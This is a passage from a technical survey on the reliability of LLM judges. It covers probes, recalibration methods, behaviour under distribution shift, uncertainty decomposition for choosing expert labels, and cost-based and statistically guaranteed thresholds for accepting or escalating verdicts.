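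A low ECE on JudgeBench doesn't prove that the probe separates correct verdicts from wrong ones, either. Assigning a confidence of 0.60 to every verdict of J1 Llama 8B would give an ECE of about 0.05 there, lower than the probe's 0.135. The probe's AUROC for this judge was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for stated confidence. Across the seven judges with reported AUROCs on JudgeBench, the probe's average lead over stated confidence was only 0.01. Its highest AUROC was 0.71, for the ordinary Qwen judge. The probe therefore mainly replaced inflated confidence with more realistic numbers.

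A developer who knows the judge's accuracy on the new population can correct the probe's confidences for the change. If the confidences for correct verdicts have the same distribution in both populations, and so do those for wrong verdicts, then by Bayes' rule the developer can convert each confidence to odds and multiply by the new accuracy's odds divided by the old accuracy's odds. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 84.4% multiplies the odds by 3.6, so a confidence of 0.65 becomes 0.87. About 200 labelled verdicts would usually be enough to estimate the new accuracy to within five percentage points.

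### Probes for order effects and preferences

A probe can also predict something narrower than correctness, such as whether a judge would change its verdict if the two responses swapped places. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained linear probes to do this. A developer can create the training labels by running the judge in both orders, without knowing the right answer. Activations from before the verdict predicted the changes in all four judges tested. The probes did better than a combination of other signals on JudgeBench and worked on a second benchmark without retraining.

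*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used probes to replace the judge's verdict, not to estimate its reliability. Across 64 open-weight judges, a small probe trained on human preferences agreed with people more often than the judge did on pairs designed to mislead the judge. The advantage mostly disappeared on tasks with a scoring rubric, where surface features did not predict the human labels. This suggests probes help most when a judge has a consistent, correctable bias.

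### Gnosis and the rest of the activations

The last token's activation is a small part of what a model computes. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, developed Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. It reads the final-layer activations of all tokens and the attention maps from every layer, which record how much weight the model gives to other tokens when processing each one. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size, so it takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length. A reward model with 8 billion parameters took 930 milliseconds on answers of up to 12,000 tokens and 2,465 milliseconds on answers of up to 24,000.

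The table gives AUROCs for detecting correct answers by Qwen3 1.7B on competition mathematics, trivia questions (TriviaQA) and academic questions (MMLU-Pro).

| Method | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, final token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis also had about half the ECE of the small network. A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B could check the answers of a related 4-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC at most 0.03 lower than a version trained for the larger model.

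The comparison with the reward model is not quite fair, because the test ranks answers to different questions together, and reward scores for different questions have no common zero point. Gnosis was also not always the best method. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 0.90 on the same TriviaQA answers and beat Gnosis by 0.92 to 0.85 on mathematics answers from GPT-OSS-20B.

These tests involve a model's own answers rather than its verdicts on answers from others. A judge might have a clearer internal signal when it has failed to solve a problem than when it has preferred the worse of two essays.

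### Causal features under distribution shift

An activation can predict correctness without helping to produce the answer. If the training questions about geography happen to be easy, a probe can learn to predict "correct" for any geography question, and it will then fail on hard ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether features that help produce the answer predict correctness more reliably on unfamiliar inputs. They used Llama 3 8B on tasks where earlier research had identified at least part of how the model gets its answers.

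In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. This requires comparing the price with each bound, and researchers can locate the activations that contain the intermediate results. To check a new prompt, Huang and colleagues copy one of these results from the model's run on that prompt into its run on another prompt, which it is known to answer correctly. They then check whether the output changes as the correct method predicts. They repeat this with several known prompts and use the share of successes as the confidence. This procedure, called counterfactual simulation, needs no examples of wrong answers.

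They also trained ordinary probes, some on the last token of the prompt and some on the causal features. All training used familiar prompts. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method after the researchers changed a detail that should not affect how to solve the task.

| Task and change | Output probability | Probe, last token | Probe, causal features | Counterfactual simulation |
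|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying who receives an object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Price between two bounds, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts, different language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, added distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

When the researchers reworded the first task instead, the AUROC of the last-token probe fell from 0.822 on familiar prompts to 0.444, worse than chance. The AUROC of the probe on causal features fell less, from 0.914 to 0.665. Counterfactual simulation performed best under eight of the ten changes tested.

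The benefit of counterfactual simulation depends on understanding the task. On MMLU, whose questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format, Huang and colleagues knew only a small part of the mechanism and found no clear advantage over output probabilities. Judging which of two answers is more helpful has no simple algorithm that a developer could check, so the method isn't yet practical for most judges.

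### How much does a probe add to output confidence?

Probes are trained on labelled verdicts, while token probabilities and stated confidence are usually used without labels. Part of a probe's apparent advantage may therefore come from the labels rather than the activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* used 4,000 labelled verdicts for its probe but didn't use them to recalibrate stated confidence.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes more fairly with signals from the model's output. Before recalibration, the probes matched or beat the output signals. After Platt scaling, the output signals largely caught up in ECE, although a linear probe still had the best Brier score.

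Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, found a similar pattern in models that call software tools. Their method decodes a rough version of the output from each layer and measures how similar it is to the final output. It assumes that an answer is more doubtful if it changes sharply in the last few layers. A classifier combines the similarities with the model's token probability. For three Llama models, the token probability alone had a calibration error of 0.18 to 0.31. Recalibrating it reduced the error to 0.03 to 0.05, and the best MICE classifiers did no better. But MICE led to better decisions about which tool calls to execute when mistakes carried a large penalty, which suggests that the layers contained extra information about individual cases.

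Other comparisons show less of an advantage for probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected hallucinations better than a probe in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, though the probe could give a warning before the model had written anything. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when models would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for entropy fitted to the same labels, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.14. The paper recommends comparing probes with a fitted output signal as the standard test of whether reading activations is worthwhile.

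Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for output confidence. The probes predicted how large a model's error would be on each next token. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's rank correlation with the error was 0.51. Controlling for the highest token probability reduced it to 0.29, and adding a control for the length of the activation vector left it unchanged. Across 14 models, the two controls removed 60% of the correlation on average.

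After these controls, the correlation was 0.31 for Mistral 7B but 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same activation size. Carmichael treats anything below 0.15 as too weak to count. The correlation can also fall below that threshold during training. In one model with 1.4 billion parameters, it dropped from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 at the end, while the model's predictions kept improving. Predicting the next token is a different task from judging, so the 60% figure may not apply to verdicts. Still, a developer can't assume that a probe that works on one judge will work on another of the same size.

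For the benchmark in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues collected 347,496 answers from six reasoning models. They trained confidence estimators, including probes, on ten datasets and tested them on six others, which covered law, medicine, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

| Estimator | Reads | AUROC | ECE |
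|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe on single steps | Activations | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Best AUROC from activations | Activations, as a graph of steps | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Text classifier | Written reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text classifier with step structure | Written reasoning | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The text classifier had the highest AUROC, even though it had no access to the model's activations. Its lead over the best activation method is small compared with the variation between models, so the safest conclusion is that the activation methods found little that another model couldn't infer from the text. More complex networks did not reliably help. Khanmohammadi and colleagues stored only one activation for each reasoning step, so methods like Gnosis that use all tokens might still do better.

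A probe can achieve a high AUROC by relying on simple cues. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness. A probe that has learned only that long reasoning often ends in a wrong answer will be useful only until the judge starts reasoning at greater length about everything. To test for this, a developer can fit a simple model that predicts correctness from output confidence, length and task type, then check whether adding the probe improves its predictions on new data.

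### Checking the probe itself

A correctness probe is also a learned evaluator, so it can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, like the judge it checks.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on the toy evaluator's embeddings and gets a confidence of 0.7 + 0.1z₂. On typical training responses, where z₂ is about 0.35 from zero, the confidence stays between 0.66 and 0.74. For B, where z₂ is 3, the confidence is 1.0, and for C the formula gives 3.7, which the cut-off reduces to 1. If a slightly different training set had given a slope of −0.1, the confidence for C would be 0. Both slopes give nearly the same predictions on the training data, so that data doesn't justify the probe's certainty about C.

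A second probe trained to detect the first one's errors would have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs, so the developer can use a distance score as a guard instead. The reference set for that score should be the verdicts used to train the probe, because an input can resemble the judge's training data but not the probe's. In the toy example, B's squared distance of 72 would show that its confidence of 1.0 is an extrapolation.

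But the guard can't correct the probe's confidence. It might flag the RewardBench pairs as unfamiliar, but it wouldn't show that the judge was more accurate on them than the probe predicted. Finding that out requires labelled verdicts from the new population, including some where the probe's confidence was high.

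## What the evaluator should report

When a verdict is uncertain, the reasoning layer can send the case to a stronger judge, pay for expert labels, ask the user what they meant, or accept either response if the difference hardly matters. Each option suits a different kind of uncertainty, so the layer can't choose among them from a single confidence number.

### A complete report

Suppose an LLM judge checks whether summaries of news articles are accurate, and its developer has labelled 1,000 of its verdicts as correct or wrong. A report on a new summary might look like this:

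| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Probability that the verdict is correct | 0.75, give or take 0.06 |
| OOD score | 62nd percentile of the 1,000 labelled news summaries |
| Likely source of doubt | Rater disagreement about whether an omission counts as an error |
| Calibration holds for | English news summaries, August 2026; judge version 3, prompt version 7 |

The layer can use the probability to weigh the consequences of a mistake, and the OOD score indicates whether that probability applies to this input. A percentile is easier to use than a raw distance, such as 8.5, because it can be interpreted without knowing the embedding. The 99th percentile always means that one reference input in a hundred lies further out. As with a probe, the reference set should be the labelled cases used to estimate the probability, not the judge's training data. However, percentiles can't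 distinguish between inputs that lie beyond the whole reference set. In the toy evaluator, B and C would both lie beyond every reference response and get the same percentile, although C is ten times as far away.

The best way to resolve doubt depends on why the evaluator is uncertain. In a close call, the two options are almost equally good, so a wrong choice does little harm. When raters disagree, each side may care a great deal, and asking the user will help more than adding a second judge. More labels help mainly when data is missing.

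If the developer merges the probability and the OOD score by lowering the probability for unfamiliar inputs, a layer that receives only the merged number will treat different cases alike. A familiar news summary might get 0.60 because 60% of such verdicts proved correct. A summary of a court ruling that lies beyond all 1,000 reference summaries might start at 0.75 and be lowered to 0.60. The news summary's 0.60 is a measured success rate that a few more labels would barely change. The court summary's 0.60 depends on a penalty that the developer made up, and 20 labelled court summaries could move it a long way in either direction.

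### Correcting the stated confidence

The 0.75 in the example comes from counting. The judge stated a confidence of 0.9 for 200 of the labelled summaries, and 150 of those verdicts were correct. For a share p̂ of n verdicts, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

The interval describes the success rate of verdicts like this one. For a single decision, the layer can use 0.75. The interval's width matters more when the developer is deciding whether to buy more labels, or when the layer accepts thousands of verdicts, because an error in the rate affects all of them at once.

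Counting only works if many verdicts share the same stated confidence s. Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit a curve to all the labelled verdicts instead:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The developer chooses the values of a and b, or T, that make the labels most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes temperature scaling as a single-parameter variant of Platt scaling and reports that it was surprisingly effective on most of the paper's image and document datasets.

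In the example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1 and therefore 0.9 into 0.75. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.1 divides the odds by 3 and gives the same result. Elsewhere the two curves differ:

| Stated confidence | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 1, b = −1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
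| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Both curves fit the 200 verdicts at 0.9 equally well, so the developer also needs labels for verdicts with other stated confidences. Temperature scaling always leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, so it is safer with few labels but cannot correct a judge that is wrong about its average accuracy.

When recalibration removes almost all the variation from a confidence signal, the signal was usually uninformative to begin with. In the master's thesis *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna (2026) fitted a temperature of 17.6 to the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B, which left every confidence between 0.44 and 0.56. Little information was lost, since the stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.51 before scaling, though Hedna objects that the scaling achieves a low calibration error by destroying information. When Hedna instead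 scaled the model's probability that its answer was true, which had an AUROC of 0.69, the results still ranged from 0.14 to 0.86.

### Why the correction doesn't carry over

Suppose the judge starts checking summaries of court rulings. The developer labels 20 verdicts whose stated confidence is 0.9 and finds 11 correct. The report should now give 0.55 ± 0.22. This interval includes 0.75, so the judge may be as accurate as before, but the labels don't justify keeping the old 0.75 ± 0.06. Narrowing the margin to ± 0.10 would take about 95 labels.

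Researchers studied this problem before LLM judges existed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark to compare how reliable classifiers' uncertainty estimates remain when the data changes. They believed nobody had yet made this comparison rigorously at that scale.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a simple reason why the correction can fail. A judge might give half of all answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. These probabilities could be accurate in one population, while in another the answers rated 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 only 25% of the time. Both populations have the same distribution of scores, and half of all answers are correct in each, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Without labels from the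 new population or an assumption about how it relates to the old one, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities there.

Afrin and Shihab also measured how often this causes problems. Eight small judges, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, graded a language model's answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. The researchers fitted corrections on 24 labelled answers from one domain, tested them on a second domain, and compared them with corrections fitted on 16 labelled answers from that second domain. The table shows the average change in Brier score and the share of 448 transfers in which the correction made the score worse.

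| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | New domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | Old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | New domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Even the best correction in the table barely beat a constant probability of 0.5, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The judges averaged 0.414 before correction, and the best correction reached about 0.243, so most of the gain probably came from pulling extreme confidences towards the middle. That helps with any overconfident judge, which would explain why temperature scaling transferred fairly well. Platt scaling also carries over an offset, b, which depends on the judge's accuracy in the old domain.

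Platt scaling fitted on an old domain can do more harm to better judges. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299, and this scaling made 55% of their transfers worse. It worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052, while using 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount. The Claude results cover only one judge, and each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so the averages are more informative than any single transfer.

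A developer can try to reuse old labels by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This works if there are enough such cases and if similar old and new cases have the same chance of being correct. In Afrin and Shihab's study, a simple classifier could separate questions from the old and new domains almost perfectly, so few old cases resembled the new ones and the weighting changed nothing.

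Other recent tests are further evidence that corrections can fail after a shift. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a version of the method based on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when transferred between mathematics datasets. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a training method that improves calibration on unfamiliar tasks but leaves visible errors.

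*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a finding by Li and Yang that about 50 new labelled examples restore most of the lost calibration, because the ranking of cases often transfers better than the confidence values do. The report's description of the population should also name the system whose work the evaluator judges. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a model that predicts whether an agent will succeed, applies it to a different agent system, and checks its calibration there.

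### Adapting while in use

Hedna's method, SECL, tries to recalibrate a model without labels while the model answers questions. A sustained change in the entropy of the model's output triggers training on 50 questions. For each question, the original model estimates whether its own answer is true and does the same for several alternatives. If the resulting probability differs enough from the stated confidence, a small weight update moves the stated confidence part of the way towards that probability.

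Hedna tested SECL on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions from four datasets presented one after another. ECE fell by 56% to 78%. With the datasets in reverse order, it fell by only 16% to 60%. AUROC also fell for three of the four models, so some of the improvement in calibration came with worse separation of right answers from wrong ones.

The method depends on the quality of the signal it learns from. When Hedna replaced the true-or-false estimate with agreement between repeated answers, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.17 to 0.43. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the true-or-false estimate was less well calibrated than the stated confidence, so SECL had no better signal to train the model on. A developer needs labels to find out which estimate is better calibrated, which is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof. The experiments tested models' confidence in their own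 answers, and a judge's estimate of whether its verdict is true may be less reliable.

Adaptation also complicates the version field, because the weights may have changed since calibration was last measured. In the paper version of the thesis, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) warn that changing weights make audits harder and recommend logging each checkpoint.

Even an ordinary recalibration needs a version number, because it changes which verdicts pass a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on other domains and kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss per decision rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

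### Combining signals without hiding unfamiliarity

A developer with labelled verdicts can combine several signals into one probability using a small logistic model, such as

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(s) + \beta_2 m + \beta_3 d$$

where s is the stated confidence, m is a measure of disagreement and d is the distance from the reference set. This is Platt scaling with extra inputs. VERDI, which combines seven features of a judge's written reasoning, works this way. Qi and colleagues deliberately kept the model small and penalised large weights to avoid overfitting on datasets with as few as 500 verdicts.

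The weights fitted on FEVER transferred best, but their AUROC on Indeed's data was only 0.76, compared with 0.86 for weights fitted on that data. The combined probability also needs its own calibration check. On one of Indeed's tasks, GPT-5.4-mini was right in 99.6% of cases, but VERDI's ECE was 0.115. The probabilities must mostly have been too low. Qi and colleagues blame overconfidence, but with errors in only 0.4% of cases, it could account for at most 0.004 of the ECE.

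Distance is useful in such a model as long as the new input lies within the range of the labelled cases. Suppose d counts standard deviations above the average distance, no labelled case has a d above 2, and the fitted log-odds of a correct verdict are 0.5 logit(s) − 0.3d, where s is the stated confidence. For a stated confidence of 0.9, the model gives a probability of 0.75 at an average distance and 0.62 at d = 2. At d = 10 it gives 0.13, which implies an 87% chance that the opposite verdict is correct, and nothing in the labelled data supports that.

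Xu and colleagues' distance-aware evaluator instead moves the probability towards 0.5, which avoids supporting the opposite verdict. But this makes an unfamiliar case look like a true tie. 0.5 may also be too low, because unfamiliar inputs can be easy, as RewardBench was for the judges in the probe experiments.

The evaluator should therefore make a weaker claim when an input is flagged as OOD. If the developer has labelled verdicts from many earlier sources, the variation in accuracy between those sources can provide a wider interval. For example, if the accuracy of verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 ranged from 55% to 90% across ten earlier sources, that range is a reasonable starting point for another source of a similar kind. Without such a record, the report should mark the probability as uncalibrated for this input, and the reasoning layer should not treat it as a success rate.

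### Choosing cases for expert labels

A developer with a limited labeling budget should spend it on cases where labels will reduce the judge's error. Entropy alone doesn't identify these cases, because it is high both when the judge lacks information and when experts disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, Composo AI, September 2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty.

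The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide their votes, and the method treats this prediction q̂ as if it were λ labels. A regression on existing labels estimates this trust λ from features such as the distance to cases that already have labels. If the developer has also collected real votes c, the combined evidence is α = λq̂ + c. Dividing α by its total gives the updated prediction m, whose entropy splits into two parts:

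$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here p is the experts' true division of votes, which remains uncertain, and y is one further vote. The epistemic part measures how much that vote would be expected to reveal about p. In the following calculation, each prediction counts as five labels:

| Predicted split | Votes so far | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
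|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | None | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 50 to 50 | Five each | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 90 to 10 | None | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Ranking by entropy places the case with ten votes as high as the unlabelled 50-to-50 case, although ten experts have already confirmed that opinion is divided. Ranking by only the epistemic part of the uncertainty places the ten-vote case last.

Lail first tested the method on a task where the true answers were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions, some of them uninformative, of 500 weighted three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out. The two uncertainty estimates measured different things, as intended. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the randomness of the die. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness.

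The test on human judgements is less conclusive. It used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled each pair by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The method was given between 0 and 10 of these labels per pair and chose 10% of the pairs to receive more. Choosing by the epistemic part removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for entropy and 8.3 for a random choice. The paper's headline result is this 83% gain over entropy, but the comparison was exploratory. The planned comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over entropy could have been due to chance.

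Choosing the least-labelled pairs removed 14.3 units. The estimated trust was nearly the same for every pair, so the epistemic ranking also mostly followed the label counts. A developer whose cases have different numbers of labels can start by choosing the pairs with the fewest. Lail's method should help more when the judge has learned some kinds of case much better than others, but no public dataset exists to test this properly.

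### Numbers, counts and words

If the reasoning layer is a program, each field should have a fixed numerical format and an explicit code for missing values. One of Afrin and Shihab's judges failed to return a usable number in 21% of its replies. The researchers replaced those replies with 0.5, which was reasonable for their experiment, but a reasoning layer would treat each 0.5 as uncertainty rather than a missing value.

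The evaluator should also state the scale it uses for confidence. In the dice experiment, the judge's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it revealed only that the die was weighted. The second figure is so low that the judge may have been using a scale from 0 to 1. A program that took these numbers literally would have favored the predictions made with no information.

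For a human reader, a count such as "150 of 200 similar verdicts were correct" is more informative than 0.75 because it includes the amount of evidence. Even someone who doesn't know what a confidence interval is can see that "11 of 20" is weaker. An interval such as 0.69 to 0.81 is more compact but needs a note that it refers to the success rate of similar verdicts. Phrases such as "probably correct" are the least precise, since they could describe both 0.55 and 0.9. A developer who prefers them should define the range for each phrase and keep the number beside it.

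A language model that receives the report may not act on the numbers. The models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested largely ignored their own stated confidence, though that experiment didn't test how models read another evaluator's report. The argument for reporting counts is based on the information they contain, not on how people respond to them. A developer can test how both models and people respond by presenting the same labelled cases in different formats and comparing how many wrong verdicts readers accept and how many correct ones they reject.

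## Accepting, checking or escalating a verdict

Once the reasoning layer has a verdict and a probability that the verdict is correct, the layer can accept it, check it (for instance with a web search) or escalate it to a stronger judge or a person. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much time and money a second opinion would take, and how often the second opinion is right.

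### The threshold that follows from costs

Let c be the probability that the verdict is correct, L the cost of acting on a wrong verdict, e the price of escalating, and s the probability that the stronger judge gets the case right. Accepting has an expected cost of L(1 − c), and escalating has an expected cost of e + L(1 − s). Accepting is therefore cheaper when

$$c > s - \frac{e}{L}$$

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 10, escalation carries a penalty of 0.5, and the stronger judge is right 95% of the time. The average penalty for escalating is then 0.5 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.0. The average penalty for accepting a verdict with confidence c is 10(1 − c), so the layer should accept only if c is above 0.90. If a person who never made mistakes gave the second opinion, the threshold would rise to 0.95.

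This is a version of Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's version, rejection has a fixed penalty, and the threshold is 1 minus that penalty divided by the penalty for an error. Here that is 1 − 1.0/10, which again gives 0.90.

The rule requires the actual probability that a verdict is right. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.91 are right only 75% of the time, the layer accepts them at an average cost of 2.5 each, when escalating would have cost 1.0. Over 200 such verdicts, this overconfidence adds 300 to the total cost. Underconfidence also wastes money. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.8 are right 97% of the time, the layer escalates them at a cost of 1.0 each, when accepting would have cost an average of 0.3.

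The value of s also has to be right for the cases that the layer escalates, which are usually harder than average. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared the commercial judge JEV with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra on 4,850 benchmark items. GPT-6 was right on 90.0% of all items, but on the 1,106 items where JEV's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 was right on only 75.0% and JEV on 67.7%. At the costs above, escalating those items would save 0.73 per case in avoided errors, for a price of 0.5. A developer who used GPT-6's overall accuracy would have expected to save 2.2.

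### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Developers often can't quantify the harm of a mistake, but they can say what share of wrong verdicts they would tolerate among those accepted. They can then use labelled cases to choose a threshold for accepting verdicts. A low observed error rate among the accepted cases could be luck, so the usual method requires an upper bound on the true error rate to stay below the tolerated share.

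If the threshold accepts m labelled cases and w of those verdicts are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate R that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\binom{m}{i}R^i(1-R)^{m-i}=\delta$$

At this error rate, a sample with w errors or fewer would turn up with probability δ, usually 0.05. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − R)^m = δ. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, a developer needs 59 accepted cases without an error to claim an error rate under 5% with 95% confidence. Every error raises the number:

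| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed, target 5% | Accepted cases needed, target 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 5 | 208 | 103 |

Five errors in 200 accepted verdicts is an observed error rate of 2.5%, but the upper bound is 5.2%, so this threshold would just miss a 5% target. These counts include only accepted cases. If the threshold accepts a third of all cases, the developer has to label about 180 to get 59 accepted ones.

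Jung, Brahman and Choi apply the same idea to a series of LLM judges in *Trust or Escalate* (2024). Each judge predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and if it isn't confident enough, it passes the comparison to the next one. The developer chooses how often the accepted verdicts should agree with people, and the calibration is designed to meet that target with high probability.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before a case goes to a person. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, without seeing a reference answer. If the entropy of its "True" or "False" verdict is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge decide again. It accepts this second verdict if the entropy is below a second threshold;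 otherwise, a person decides. The developer chooses the two thresholds together, counting errors among all verdicts accepted at either step.

The test used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, randomly split 100 times into halves for calibration and testing. In every setting, the average share of wrong verdicts among those accepted was at or below the target. This is limited evidence for the method's guarantee, which is that 95% of calibrations will meet the target, because the average can meet it even when many individual calibrations miss.

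A weak confidence signal reduces the share of verdicts that the layer can accept, but the guarantee still holds. The table gives this share for one judge, Qwen3-8B, with a target error rate of 20%.

| Dataset | Without search | With search | With search, corrected for trying many thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
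| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Part of the gain from searching may not come from the search results. On HotpotQA, searching raised the share of verdicts the layer could accept from 5% to 74%, but the share still reached 57% when the researchers ran the second prompt with no results in it. Asking the judge to check its own first verdict raised it only to 7%. The paper credits the retrieved evidence, but the wording of the second prompt alone seems to have made the judge's entropy more informative.

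The last column addresses a weakness in the guarantee, which holds for a threshold pair chosen in advance. Badshah and colleagues instead searched all pairs of entropy values in the calibration data and kept the one that accepted the most verdicts. With 1,000 calibration questions there can be a million pairs, and some may meet the bound by luck. Dividing δ by the number of pairs restores the guarantee, but a million pairs raises the number of error-free cases required from 59 to 328. At a target of 10%, the corrected method accepted at most 1% of verdicts on any of the four datasets, while the uncorrected one accepted 63% on TriviaQA and 87% on PopQA.

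The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Still, the paper's main results don't use it, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them. A developer can avoid most of the extra strictness by fixing a short list of thresholds before looking at the labels. With ten candidate thresholds, 104 error-free cases are enough for a 5% target.

### What fails under distribution shift

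All these bounds assume that the labelled cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same population. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee is no more reliable on the new inputs than a recalibrated confidence is. For example, a bound calculated on news summaries doesn't apply to court rulings, and labelling more news summaries would only make the bound more precise for news summaries.

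The assumption can fail without much harm if the shift is mild. In one experiment, *Trust or Escalate* calibrated its method on comparisons between responses from one group of language models and tested it on responses from other models. Over 1,000 random splits, the method met its target for agreement with people more than 90% of the time, and it accepted slightly fewer verdicts. However, both groups came from the same collection, so the kinds of request were probably similar.

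Badshah and colleagues tested another mild shift by repeating their web searches about three months later, with the same questions, answers and judge. On average, the old and new lists of top results had an overlap of only 0.30 on TriviaQA and 0.24 on HotpotQA, but the average error rate stayed below every target. Badshah and colleagues say that a new calibration is required after a change to the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, that model changes at every step.

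Larger shifts in the data make such guarantees fail more often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests a related family of guarantees on tasks such as question answering and finding names in text. When the researchers calibrated on earlier data and tested on later data, a fixed threshold missed its risk target in 15 of 25 configurations, while a version that keeps adjusting its threshold missed in only one. When they calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both versions missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The average risk on the new datasets was between 0.40 and 0.84, against a target of 0.10, so the model would have had to abstain on nearly everything to meet it.

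*SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026), a paper on abstention under distribution shift, notes that passing uncertain cases from a low-compute decision model to a higher-compute judge works on familiar data. But it adds that earlier studies of such models offer no guarantee on how many verdicts will be wrong.

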